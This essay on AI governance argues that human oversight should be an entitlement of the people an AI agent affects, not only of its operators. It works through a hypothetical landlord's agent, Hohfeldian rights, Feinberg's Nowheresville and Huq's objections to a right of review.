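# Human oversight as an entitlement of the people an AI system affects

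## The people around an AI agent and what human oversight means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law study how to do it well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer and less severe.

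On one view, human oversight is a property of an AI system and the people who run it, meaning that somebody monitors the system and can stop or correct it. On another view, oversight is an entitlement of the people the system affects. If someone loses their home because of an AI system's decision, somebody owes them a chance to question the decision, have a human review it, and have it put right if it was wrong. Oversight in the first sense can most easily exist without the second, or the second without the first, where AI systems act on people who never chose to use them.

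### An agent and the people it reaches

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that carries out many kinds of task by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. A chatbot's answer changes little until somebody acts on it. With an agent, the user states a goal and a language model selects a first step, such as opening a file or sending an email. Surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which selects the next one, and so on until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this software the harness. It holds the permissions, keeps the logs and contains any points where the process pauses for a person. The user does not approve every step, and not having to is much of the reason for using an agent.

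A hypothetical landlord lets sixty flats and subscribes to an AI agent sold by a property-software company. The agent can read the rent account, send letters and emails, answer enquiries about empty flats, and log in to a tenant-screening service, which collects records on renters and sells reports to landlords. One morning the landlord types a single instruction: "Deal with the late rent and fill the vacancies." By the afternoon the agent has sent a tenant a notice ending the tenancy and reported the same tenant to the screening service for two months' unpaid rent. It has also rejected an applicant for an empty flat because of a screening report that the applicant has never seen. The tenant had paid both months, but the bank transfers carried the wrong flat number, so the agent counted the rent as missing. Neither the tenant nor the applicant uses the agent, and neither may know it exists.

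The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer is the one that uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux (*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, 2026) take both terms from the AI Act and find them useful well beyond it. In the example, the software company is the provider and the landlord is the deployer.

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists the principals as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its programming interface, and the end users. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a chain of command made up of its own rules and the instructions of the company, developers and users. Both lists include the landlord, as a user, but not the tenant or the applicant.

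They do get some attention in these documents. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that because models now take more consequential actions, they need good judgment where instructions run out, while staying "faithful to human intent and oversight". One of the values in the new version is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That could help the tenant a good deal, since an agent built on such a model might ask about two missing payments before it sends a notice. But the tenant still can't instruct the agent and has nobody to complain to.

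An affected person is someone whose interests an AI decision or action changes, whether or not they use the system. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long had a similar figure, the third party. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) sets out the three parties in agency law: the principal, the agent and the third party with whom the agent deals. Third parties would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the gains from what their agents do and disown the harms, so the law guards against this. The tenant and the applicant fit the description of a third party fairly well. But an affected person need not deal with the agent. The tenant's children could also lose their home, though they have never exchanged a message with the software.

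Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the word to an "externality of action". The example there is an agent that misreads a vendor's web page and orders the wrong supplies. The order moves money between the vendor, a rival and a manufacturer, and it may endanger workers if safety depends on the part, yet none of them had any say in the delegation behind the order. The expected harm is a product of four terms, which one then adds up over every party the action reaches:

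expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × authority to act × propagation

The last term sets an agent apart from a careless clerk, because an agent that misreads one page may place forty bad orders before anyone looks, where the clerk would place one. In the landlord's case, the agent will treat every transfer with a wrong flat number as missing rent, every month, until somebody corrects the matching.

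### Gates and switches

Most discussion of the overseer's role relies on two phrases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and people use both loosely. Baum and Laux note that "human-in-the-loop" can describe an annotator who supplies labels whenever a learning system requests them, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting the arrangements by cause, and the practical test is what happens if the human does nothing.

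A human is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if and only if every run in which nobody outside the process intervenes produces a decision, but the human can intervene to prevent, modify or override that decision or to change the process itself.

Suppose the software drafts the termination notice and holds it until the landlord approves it. If the landlord goes on holiday, no notice is sent. Now suppose the software announces that it will send the notice at six o'clock unless the landlord cancels it. The tenant then gets the notice even if the landlord is away. An influential scale of automation levels places these arrangements next to each other, at five and six, which suggests that the second is only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux reply that the human's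 causal role has changed in kind. The example supports them, because the landlord must act to send the notice in the first arrangement and to stop it in the second.

A landlord who must approve every notice before it goes out is still in the loop, even after approving thirty without reading them. When notices go out by default, a landlord who watches closely and lets one through has made no causal difference to that notice. The watching still has value, because the landlord would have stopped the notice on spotting a fault.

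The label for an arrangement also depends on which process is being described. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, selects its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. Similarly, the landlord's software might hold termination notices for approval, file reports with the screening service unless the landlord cancels them, and reject applicants at once under criteria the landlord set a month ago. Whether an agent like this has "a human in the loop" therefore depends on the kind of action.

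### Before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop arrangements further, by when the human can act.

In the synchronous mode, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene before a decision takes effect. For example, the landlord sees the notice on a dashboard and cancels it. The review is synchronous as long as it happens before the letters are sent, even if the software holds the day's letters until evening.

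In the asynchronous mode, the review comes afterwards. On Friday the landlord reads the week's log, notices that the agent mishandles transfers with a wrong flat number, and changes the setting, which helps next month's tenants. The tenant who received a notice on Tuesday still has it, and the screening service still has the report. A decent landlord would withdraw both, but that is a separate act. Asynchronous correction, as Baum and Laux define it, aims to change the system's future behaviour and does not alter the decision already made.

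The anticipatory mode means setting limits beforehand. The landlord might forbid the agent to send a termination notice for less than one month's arrears, or to report a tenant to a screening service before sending two reminders. This differs from ordinary product design because the landlord sets the limits for this particular use, while the system is in service, and can revise them after seeing how the agent behaves. Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory oversight may remain workable for agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to check each decision. It may also be the mode that helps tenants most, since a well-drawn limit prevents wrongful notices altogether. The limit would not have protected this tenant, however, because the rent account showed two months missing and the notice was therefore allowed. Anticipatory oversight provides no further protection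 once a mistaken decision has passed the limits.

Providers can do some of this work too. Baum and Laux describe the deployer's cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system as part of a longer period, from first release to withdrawal, during which the provider remains responsible for design and updates. The software company could correct the payment matching for all its customers in one update, which would be valuable but would again come after the tenant's letter.

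### Who counts as an overseer

A person can hold any of these positions and still be useless in it. Baum and Laux therefore define a human overseer separately, as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor the process consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. They treat this as a demanding form of the on-the-loop role. The landlord who approves notices over breakfast is a gate but doesn't meet this definition. A property manager would meet it if the landlord trained them in how the agent matches payments and gave them the time and authority to halt it, even if most letters went out without the manager handling them.

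The same person may be both gate and overseer, and small landlords will often have no one else to ask. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, since someone who helps run a process is badly placed to judge it from outside. They recommend adding an independent overseer at another level, or designing the system to show where the person's judgment disagrees with an outside benchmark.

Baum and Laux also distinguish overseers who form their judgment alongside the system from those who form it through the system. A manager who checks the bank statement for the tenant's payment is working alongside the agent, which they call a complementary arrangement. After a year of reading the agent's risk scores, the manager may have come to see tenants in the agent's terms and be unable to reach the same judgment without them. This arrangement is hybrid, and it gradually weakens the independence that oversight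 needs.

### The tenant opens the letter

The landlord could adopt all of these measures: termination notices would wait for approval, a trained manager would watch the dashboard, somebody would read the log every Friday, and written limits would bind the agent. The landlord could also add the three layers that Gaube and colleagues recommend: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance over many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. The manager could still glance at the rent account, see two months missing and approve the notice.

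The tenant then opens a letter that does not mention an agent and gives a reply address that nobody reads. The tenant has a bank statement that would settle the matter in a minute, but is the only person involved who has no way to intervene. Shi and DiFranzo describe the general case, in which an operator can hold a complete technical record of what an agent did while the affected person has no notice of the action, no reference number for it and no way to get it corrected. Even a perfectly corrigible agent, meaning one disposed to accept correction or shutdown from those with the authority to order it, would not help the tenant, because the tenant has no such authority.

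Baum and Laux intend their definitions to describe causal positions, so none of this is a mistake. They say that a position alone does not make oversight effective, and they would add preparation, information, capacity and authority, all of which belong to the overseer. The tenant appears only as one of the people at risk.

A worked example in Gaube and colleagues follows the same pattern. An employer uses software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more so for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual cases and may disregard the score. A technician monitors the figures for whole groups of applicants, and a compliance officer assesses whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Either the technician or the compliance officer can stop the software. The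 three report to one another. The manager also writes to the applicants, but the example gives a rejected applicant no way to tell any of the three that the microphone was faulty. Elsewhere, Gaube and colleagues mention a hospital compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained on the basis of patients' reports. Those reports are used as evidence about the model, but no one in the example has to answer the patient.

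Other researchers have a wider idea of what oversight could include. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a seminar where the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed forms of human involvement. Her list included having a person examine an AI system's output after someone contests it, and monitoring that begins only when an affected person asks for it. She added that the AI Act's concept of oversight covers only part of that list. A working group at the same seminar considered self-driving vehicles supervised by a remote overseer. Passengers in these vehicles can do nothing except contact the overseer, which gives them little power but still more than the tenant has.

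Tenants can telephone their landlords, and some go to court. But this oversight doesn't settle whether the landlord has to listen, or whether the call reaches anyone who can halt the agent and retrieve the report from the screening service. The applicant is worse off than the tenant, and may not know there is anything to ask about.

A defender of oversight as a property can fairly argue that the tenant would rather never have received the notice than have a right to dispute it, and that better overseers are the way to prevent such notices. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing whether a person affected by a decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The landlord's arrangement could satisfy every definition in Baum and Laux and still fail this test because the tenant can't see how to challenge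 the notice. This leaves open whether oversight is complete when the right people can control the system, or only when the people it affects can call on that control.

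## What it means to be entitled to oversight

Saying that the tenant is "entitled" to a review of the notice might mean only that the tenant may complain. It might also mean that the landlord has to deal with the complaint, or that the landlord can't abolish the complaints procedure. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, developed a scheme that distinguishes these meanings, and philosophers of rights still widely accept it.

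### Hohfeld's four elements

*Rights* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the elements that make up familiar rights in Hohfeld's scheme: the liberty (or privilege), the claim, the power and the immunity.

A person is at liberty to do something if and only if they have no duty not to do it. The tenant is at liberty to write the landlord an angry letter, but that liberty does not oblige the landlord to keep it.

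Person A has a claim against B that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it, as an employer has a duty to an employee to pay wages. If the tenant has a claim to a review, a landlord who throws the letter away breaches a duty to the tenant.

A power is the ability to change what someone is entitled or obliged to do. For example, a ship's captain creates a duty by ordering a midshipman to scrub the deck. Hohfeld calls the midshipman's position a "liability", which here does not mean having to pay damages.

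A person has an immunity when somebody else lacks such a power over them. For example, a tenant has an immunity against the landlord if the landlord cannot cancel the tenant's claim by rewriting the house rules.

Most rights combine several of these. The owner of a computer may use it, has a claim that others leave it alone, can lend or sell it, and is immune from having a stranger give it away. The entitlement to oversight also combines several, beginning with a power. A tenant who disputes a notice gives the landlord a duty to reconsider it, just as an innkeeper acquires a duty to a traveller only when the traveller asks for a room and offers to pay. A landlord with sixty flats does not owe every tenant a review every morning.

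*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this analysis to AI agents. It defines being answerable as being subject to other people's power to demand a justification. Its example is an agent that does a secretary's work. A student who received too little supervision, or a collaborator whose confidential work the agent mishandled, can demand that the principal answer. They can exercise this power only if the deployment recognises them as people who may ask and gives them access to the record of the agent's actions. This makes the immunity more important, because the tenant has little to rely on if the landlord decides who counts as a recognised party and can revise the list after a complaint.

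### From a property to a relation

The two views of oversight now come apart in their grammar:

Oversight as a property: person H oversees system S.

Oversight as an entitlement: affected person X has a claim against duty-bearer Y that Y do Z.

In the first line, H is the property manager and S is the agent, and the tenant does not appear. In the second, X is the tenant and Y is the landlord. Z is what the landlord must do: reconsider the notice, reply, and put things right if the notice was wrong. The landlord may ask the manager to do the work, but the duty stays with the landlord. The tenant may have a separate claim against the screening service to have its report corrected.

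An AI system can be overseen well without the people it affects being entitled to oversight, and they can be entitled to it even when the oversight is poor. For example, a landlord with no dashboard, logs or trained staff oversees an AI agent badly, but the tenants still have an entitlement if the landlord must reconsider any notice they dispute.

Human rights law has a similar structure. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) describes the right to an effective remedy as a "secondary" right, which exists so that states and other duty-holders address violations of primary rights such as privacy or equality. The entitlement to oversight is also secondary, in that it protects other things the tenant cares about, chiefly the home. But it applies earlier than a remedy does, because the tenant can demand a review before anybody has established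 that the notice was wrong.

### Nowheresville

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970) imagined Nowheresville, a world much like ours except that hardly anyone in it has rights. Its people are kind and help one another out of sympathy. They have duties under law or conscience, but they do not owe these duties to each other. Motorists stop at red lights because the law says so. If two cars collide, neither driver has grounds for complaint against the other, whoever was at fault. Masters usually reward servants who work well, because it seems fitting. The servants are grateful for a reward but don't feel wronged if they get none.

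Feinberg then added contracts, promises and property to Nowheresville, under an arrangement he called a sovereign right-monopoly. People there have real obligations under their contracts, but they owe them to God, an elite or a single ruler rather than to each other. Feinberg modelled this on the sovereign in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who owes his duty to treat subjects well to God, and can therefore harm subjects without wronging them. He also drew a comparison with a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will happily apologise to his father, but he resents apologising to his brother, because that would admit that he can wrong his brother.

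A building could be run the same way. Suppose the software company has fixed the payment matching. An independent and conscientious overseer checks every termination notice against the bank records and can halt the agent. A public inspector audits the landlord each quarter and can impose fines. Wrong notices are now very rare, and when the overseer finds one, the tenant gets a prompt and friendly letter withdrawing it. Everyone involved has duties concerning the tenants, but the overseer and the software company owe theirs to the landlord, and the landlord owes his to the inspector. After a mistake, the landlord apologises to the inspector. The tenants can hope for the friendly letter, but they are not entitled to it.

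This well-supervised building lacks what Feinberg thought Nowheresville lacked, the activity of claiming. He separated claiming something from claiming *that* something is so. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone acting for Jones, can claim the money. A tenant with a wrong notice is in the bystander's position. The tenant can tell the overseer about the mistake, as a neighbour could, and the overseer will probably listen, but nobody acquires a duty to the tenant by being told.

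A person can make a claim in this sense without being right. Anyone with a case of "at least minimal plausibility", in Feinberg's phrase, has a right to a fair hearing, even if the hearing goes against them. This suits oversight well, because a tenant who produces a bank statement is entitled to have somebody consider it, even if it turns out that the payment was for a different month.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, violating a duty owed to a particular person wrongs that person and normally calls for apology and compensation, while violating a duty owed to nobody in particular is simply doing wrong. The landlord who owes his duties to the inspector may give the tenant money after a wrongful notice, but the money would be a gift rather than compensation.

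Feinberg argued that even tenants who are safe in their homes lack something important if they have no claims, because claiming gives people self-respect and lets them look others in the eye as equals. This is the weakest part of his case. Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a set of teaching notes, objects that being able to criticise might be enough. The people of Nowheresville could surely tell a bad master that he had behaved badly, and it isn't obvious that they would respect themselves less than we do. Feinberg's picture of self-respect is appealing, but he offered no evidence that people without claims lack it.

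The reply is less convincing about how anyone would know that outcomes are good. According to the manager's records, the original notice was a good outcome, and only the tenant had evidence that it wasn't. If the thought experiment assumes that the overseer always finds out whether an outcome is good, the practical loss becomes small. But the tenant would still depend on the landlord and the inspector, who could lower their standards without breaking any duty to the tenant. Whether avoiding that dependence justifies the burdens of an entitlement depends on the reasons for and against it, not on how "entitlement" is defined.

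### Giving up the right, and holding it unawares

Philosophers disagree about what rights do for the people who have them, and this affects who could hold an entitlement to oversight. Will theorists believe that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. H. L. A. Hart described the right-holder as "a small scale sovereign". For example, the owner of a computer can release a friend from the duty to leave it alone by letting the friend use it. Interest theorists believe that rights exist to make their holders better off. In Joseph Raz's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely cited, a person has a right if some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason, other things being equal, for holding others to be under a duty.

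Suppose the landlord offers twenty pounds a month off the rent to tenants who agree to treat the agent's decisions as final. To a will theorist, having a right includes the power to accept such an offer, and a right that its holder could never waive would not be the holder's right at all. This view has trouble with the right not to be enslaved, which many people think can never be waived. An interest theorist can say that the tenant's interest in a secure home is too important to trade for twenty pounds, and that the waiver should have no effect. The two may still agree on a rule that lets a tenant drop any particular dispute, perhaps after finding a better flat, but not sign away all future disputes in advance. A will theorist need not object to this rule, because the tenant still controls each case.

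A tenant's waiver would not release the landlord from every duty, however. Feinberg noted that when the criminal law backs up a personal right, the duty to obey the law remains even if the right-holder waives the right. Similarly, the landlord's duty under a public regulation to monitor the agent would continue even after all sixty tenants had taken the discount.

The tenant's children will lose their home too, and children are a standard difficulty for the will theory. Small children can't exercise control over anyone's duties, so on the simplest version of the theory they have no rights. Neil MacCormick took this as proof that the theory is false. *Children's Rights*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Hart's response, which was that a representative such as a parent could exercise the choice for them. The representative should choose as the child would if the child were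 able to, but it is often impossible to know what the child would choose. Somebody must also be able to hold the representative to this task. The philosopher Hillel Steiner asked whether it matters if the right belongs to the child or to an adult who will do their best for the child.

Who holds the claim can matter in the landlord's case. The tenant may be tired of the flat and glad to go, but have a fifteen-year-old daughter who has exams in a month and needs to stay near her school. If only the tenant holds the claim, it disappears when the tenant gives it up and leaves. If the daughter has her own claim, someone else might bring it for her. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing (2003)* gives a reason to think she does. Adults who violate their duties regarding children owe the children compensation, and adults cannot cancel those duties by releasing one another from them. Both facts would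 be strange if the duties were owed only to other adults.

The rejected applicant's case is different because the applicant may never learn that an agent was involved. Feinberg allowed that a person can have a claim without knowing it, but he thought a right one could not make claim to would be very imperfect. Proponents of the will theory have good reason to conclude that the landlord must tell the applicant about the rejection and its source, because control that the holder can't use is worth little. Interest theorists can also support notice, but they can go further and ask the landlord to check a sample of rejections without waiting for complaints, since the applicant has an interest in a fair decision whether or not they ever hear of it. Requiring both notice and checks would protect the applicant better than requiring either alone. In practice, notice is rare, even among the 30 items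 in Shi and DiFranzo's material on AI agents that clearly showed effects on third parties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agency law's rules on third parties depend on what the third party knows about the principal and the agent, so agency law gives limited help here.

Some philosophers think the dispute between the two theories is a mistake. Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, reports Siegfried Van Duffel's view that they describe different kinds of right. Gopal Sreenivasan's hybrid theory seems to fit oversight better. On this theory, a claim-right gives its holder as much control over another's duty as advances the holder's interests. The tenant would then have a lot of control and the small child none, but both would have a claim.

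### Rights and safeguards that look similar

Many governments have endorsed a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* describes three forms of it: contesting an AI system's decision before a human reviewer, choosing a human decision-maker instead, and keeping machines out of certain decisions altogether. Only the right to contest resembles an entitlement to oversight. For example, if a human letting agent rejects an applicant because of a secret screening report, the applicant has had a human decision but still has nobody to question.

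An automated complaints desk is a harder case. The tenant uploads the bank statement, and a second program finds the payment within seconds and withdraws the notice. No human has reviewed the dispute, but the tenant would gain nothing by insisting on human review. Shany observes that people may have good reason to demand AI where it meets a higher standard than humans do. But the second program might reject the statement because the transfer carries the wrong flat number. The tenant then needs a person, because a program cannot have a duty to answer. The landlord can therefore use software to handle disputes, provided that a tenant who loses can reach somebody responsible for the result.

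A right to an explanation is easier to distinguish from a right to oversight. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, in the European Union it now means a description of how a person's data led to the result, detailed enough for them to check and contest it. The landlord could give the tenant a perfect explanation by saying that the account shows no payment for this flat in either month. This would help the tenant see the error, but it would not make anyone correct it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) treats explanation as a likely prerequisite for contesting a decision, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues more generally that explanations alone do not satisfy a right to contest.

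But the applicant's score may come from a model that even the screening service can't explain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* treats answerability as independent of whether anyone can give a technically adequate answer, and this seems right. The landlord can still set the score aside, read the applicant's references and decide again. If the landlord has no other way to judge the application, the entitlement does very little for the applicant, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* questions whether anyone should automate a decision in that situation.

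Suppose the applicant ticked a box accepting automated screening. In Hohfeld's terms, this consent gives the landlord a liberty to use the agent, but it doesn't follow that the applicant has given up the claim to a review of what the agent then does. A patient who agrees to surgery can still complain about how the surgeon performs it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that, under European data protection law, a person who explicitly consents to an automated decision likewise keeps the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the result.

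Public consultation gives people a say in the rules, but it is often poor. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which examines AI policy documents including ones from California and Washington state, quotes a participant who complained that "there were no community voices". The documents name harms and vulnerable groups fairly clearly but give less detail about how anyone would route a complaint or require a correction. Better consultation might improve that, but it would not replace the review of individual decisions. Suppose the landlord holds a vote on the agent and fifty of the sixty tenants approve, including the one who later gets the wrong notice. That tenant helped choose the rule but needs a review just as much when the agent misapplies it. The ten who voted against the agent have the same claim to a review as the fifty who approved.

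An agent's settings let its user decide what it may do. The landlord usually controls them, and as Shi and DiFranzo put it, the party who grants permission and the party who needs a remedy are often different people. A generous landlord might give tenants a setting too, such as a button in an app that pauses any notice for a week. This would give tenants real control, and some might prefer it to a complaints procedure. But nobody would have to consider why a tenant pressed the button, and the notice would go ahead after a week. The landlord could also remove the button in the next update. The button would become an entitlement only if the landlord owed the tenant a review during that week and could not withdraw the arrangement at will.

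### Oversight as contestation

Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, criticise Article 14 of the AI Act for reducing oversight to a lone operator with a stop button, and propose making it a way to contest decisions instead of a supervisory mechanism. Legal rulings, they reason, are open to argument because they rest on ambiguous human language, whereas engineers prize accuracy. They see a danger in efforts to make AI decisions beyond challenge, because a system with a reputation for accuracy may become harder to dispute. In the well-supervised building, a low error rate could make the overseer less inclined to believe the one tenant with a genuine grievance.

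Santuber and colleagues made their case partly through an art installation, shown at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz in 2025. Visitors faced 34 glowing red buttons and 33 screens of police, military and protest footage, which computer-vision software was searching for weapons and other threats. Pressing a button might start the software looking for a target or draw boxes around objects. Visitors had no manual, the buttons' effects were randomised, and no button could stop the system from doing harm. The artists intended the confusion and wanted visitors to discuss it with one another. For them, the question becomes "what we ought to contest together".

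The proposal is valuable because it takes oversight out of the hands of a single operator, and it comes closer than Article 14 does to the situation of the people affected. It still differs from an entitlement because the challenge is collective, and Santuber and colleagues are more worried about the rule of law as a whole than about any one person's rights. In the relation "X has a claim against Y that Y do Z", they make X a large, open-ended group and don't specify Y or Z. Feinberg said that people who declare a right of this kind, before anybody has a duty to supply the good in question, use the word "right" in a "manifesto sense". He had some sympathy with them, because such declarations can lead to real rights later. The tenant with a bank statement needs a real right, one that requires a particular landlord to read it.

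## Arguments that people are owed oversight, and the replies

A landlord might reasonably ask why anyone should have a duty to read the tenant's bank statement. Reviewing complaints takes time and money, and the money might do more good if spent on a better agent. There are four arguments for the duty, based on accuracy, freedom from unchecked power, respect and legitimacy.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected versions of all four. He was writing about governments that use machine learning to decide matters such as bail and welfare, and he argued against a right to have a human decide instead. Because people already shape every automated system when they choose its data and goals, he concluded that such a right is meaningful only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified somebody. That is close to the review the tenant wants, so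 most of his objections apply here too.

### Accuracy

1. Automated decisions are sometimes wrong, and a wrong decision can cost a person a great deal.
2. Review corrects some of these errors.
3. The corrections are worth more than the reviews cost.
4. Therefore deployers owe affected people a review.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out a constitutional test of this kind in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him he no longer seemed to be disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped that summer. He argued that he should have had a hearing first, as the Court had required for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

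The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost. It ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a mistaken cut-off would probably hurt him less than it would hurt a welfare recipient. The decision to end benefits also depended mainly on medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve.

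The test binds public bodies, not private landlords, but anyone can weigh the same factors. As a made-up example, suppose a wrong decision costs the affected person 2,000 euros, and a review costs 30 euros and catches 40% of errors.

value of a review = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

If 5% of decisions are wrong, a review is worth 0.05 × 0.40 × 2,000 = 40 euros, which is more than the 30 euros it costs. If a better agent gets only 2% wrong, a review is worth 16 euros, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is an error rate of 3.75%, so this argument weakens as systems improve. It is stronger when the stakes are higher. If a wrongful eviction costs the tenant 20,000 euros, a review is worth more than it costs until the error rate falls to 0.375%.

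Huq doubts that reviewers remove more errors than they add. In the example, suppose they also overturn 1% of the correct decisions, at a cost of 2,000 euros each. With 5% of decisions wrong, this costs 0.95 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 19 euros per review, which cuts the value of a review from 40 euros to 21. The review now loses money, although the reviewers make few mistakes. Huq cites research in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. This is a good reason not to let the property manager adjust risk scores by instinct. It is a weaker reason to deny the tenant a review, because the tenant has a document that the agent never saw.

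Huq considers the similar case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. Huq replies that the right would also be used by people with bad claims, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, and that they may persuade a reviewer anyway. He also expects wealth and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of their cases.

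But the calculation above assumed that somebody reviews every decision. If people have to ask for a review, the result depends on the error rate among those who ask. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and 100 people request a review. If they are no likelier than anyone else to have a wrong decision, two of them do, and the reviews lose money. If four of them do, the reviews cost 3,000 euros and are worth 3,200. So the people who ask need only be about twice as likely as average to have a wrong decision. Tenants usually know whether they have paid their rent, so this assumption seems modest for disputes like this one. It is less safe for risk scores, because applicants can't know whether their score is wrong. Huq's point about class also still holds, since a review system can pay for itself while mostly helping confident people.

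Huq also objects that if the agent lacks some information, the landlord should improve the agent, and that reviewing cases one at a time may even delay the improvement. That would be persuasive if the landlord already knew about the wrong flat numbers, but the tenant's complaint may be how the landlord finds out. Huq allows that individual reviews could help diagnose such faults.

The accuracy argument gives weaker support to the claim that this particular tenant is owed a review. Huq points out that a mistake does not by itself wrong the person who suffers it, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. Adding up costs over all tenants does not meet this objection, because it would favor random audits over complaints if the audits saved more money. Even so, Eldridge had much more protection than the tenant has. The agency gave him its reasons, access to its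 evidence and a chance to reply before it stopped his benefits. Afterwards he could have asked for reconsideration, then a full hearing, and finally gone to court, with back pay if he won. The Court was deciding when he should get a hearing, and nobody disputed that he should get one.

### Non-domination

Another argument does not depend on how often the agent is wrong:

1. It wrongs a person if somebody else has unchecked power over the most important choices in their life, even if the holder uses that power well.
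2. A deployer whose AI agent makes decisions about people's homes, and who doesn't have to answer to them, has such power.
3. A right to contest the decisions puts a check on it.
4. Therefore the deployer owes affected people that right.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) argues that one agent dominates another's choice by having the power to interfere in it more or less at will, for example by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. He traces the idea to the Romans, who thought that a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. His example is an employer who lets an employee speak freely about politics but could fire them for it. The employee still needs the employer's permission to speak. Pettit is mainly concerned with "basic liberties", which include moving house and entering into contracts. He thinks people have enough protection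 when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

A tenant could easily fail this test even if the landlord has never sent a wrongful notice. If the landlord can ignore any dispute about the rent, the tenant has a reason not to complain about the damp in the bathroom.

Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, thinks the more serious evil is subordination, which means being ranked beneath somebody else. As Pettit describes the view, subordination exists only if the people involved notice the difference in power, whereas a person can be dominated without knowing it. The rejected applicant has never heard of the landlord's agent, so on Kolodny's view it is hard to see what wrongs the applicant apart from the mistake. Pettit answers that people who later learn that someone had this kind of power over them will recognise that they were in a bad position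 all along. This seems right about the applicant, though it would be less obvious if the agent had made no mistake.

In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automation can reduce domination, because only an agent with a will can dominate people and software has no will. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has a lot of discretion, even if the public approved the rule and can appeal against its use. An automated system applies the same criteria to everyone, whether or not they are polite. Some tenants would prefer software to a landlord whose decisions depend on mood.

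But Sparks and Jayaram limit this claim. They describe a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. The public has no say in who runs the bank, customers can't contest the decisions, and the criteria aren't ones everybody could accept. This algorithm simply carries out the bankers' will. The landlord is in the same position as the bank. The agent's criteria are also less fixed than those of the systems Sparks and Jayaram have in mind, such as traffic cameras, because it worked from one typed sentence and could have sent a reminder instead of a notice.

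Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, goes further and argues that AI systems themselves dominate people. In Maas's view, everyone in a digital society is dominated, because basic liberties increasingly depend on systems that ineffective regulation leaves unaccountable. The argument fits badly with Pettit's view that a dominating agent must be aware of its power. It is simpler to say that the landlord dominates the tenant through the software. Maas's point about regulation still applies, because weak rules leave the landlord unchecked.

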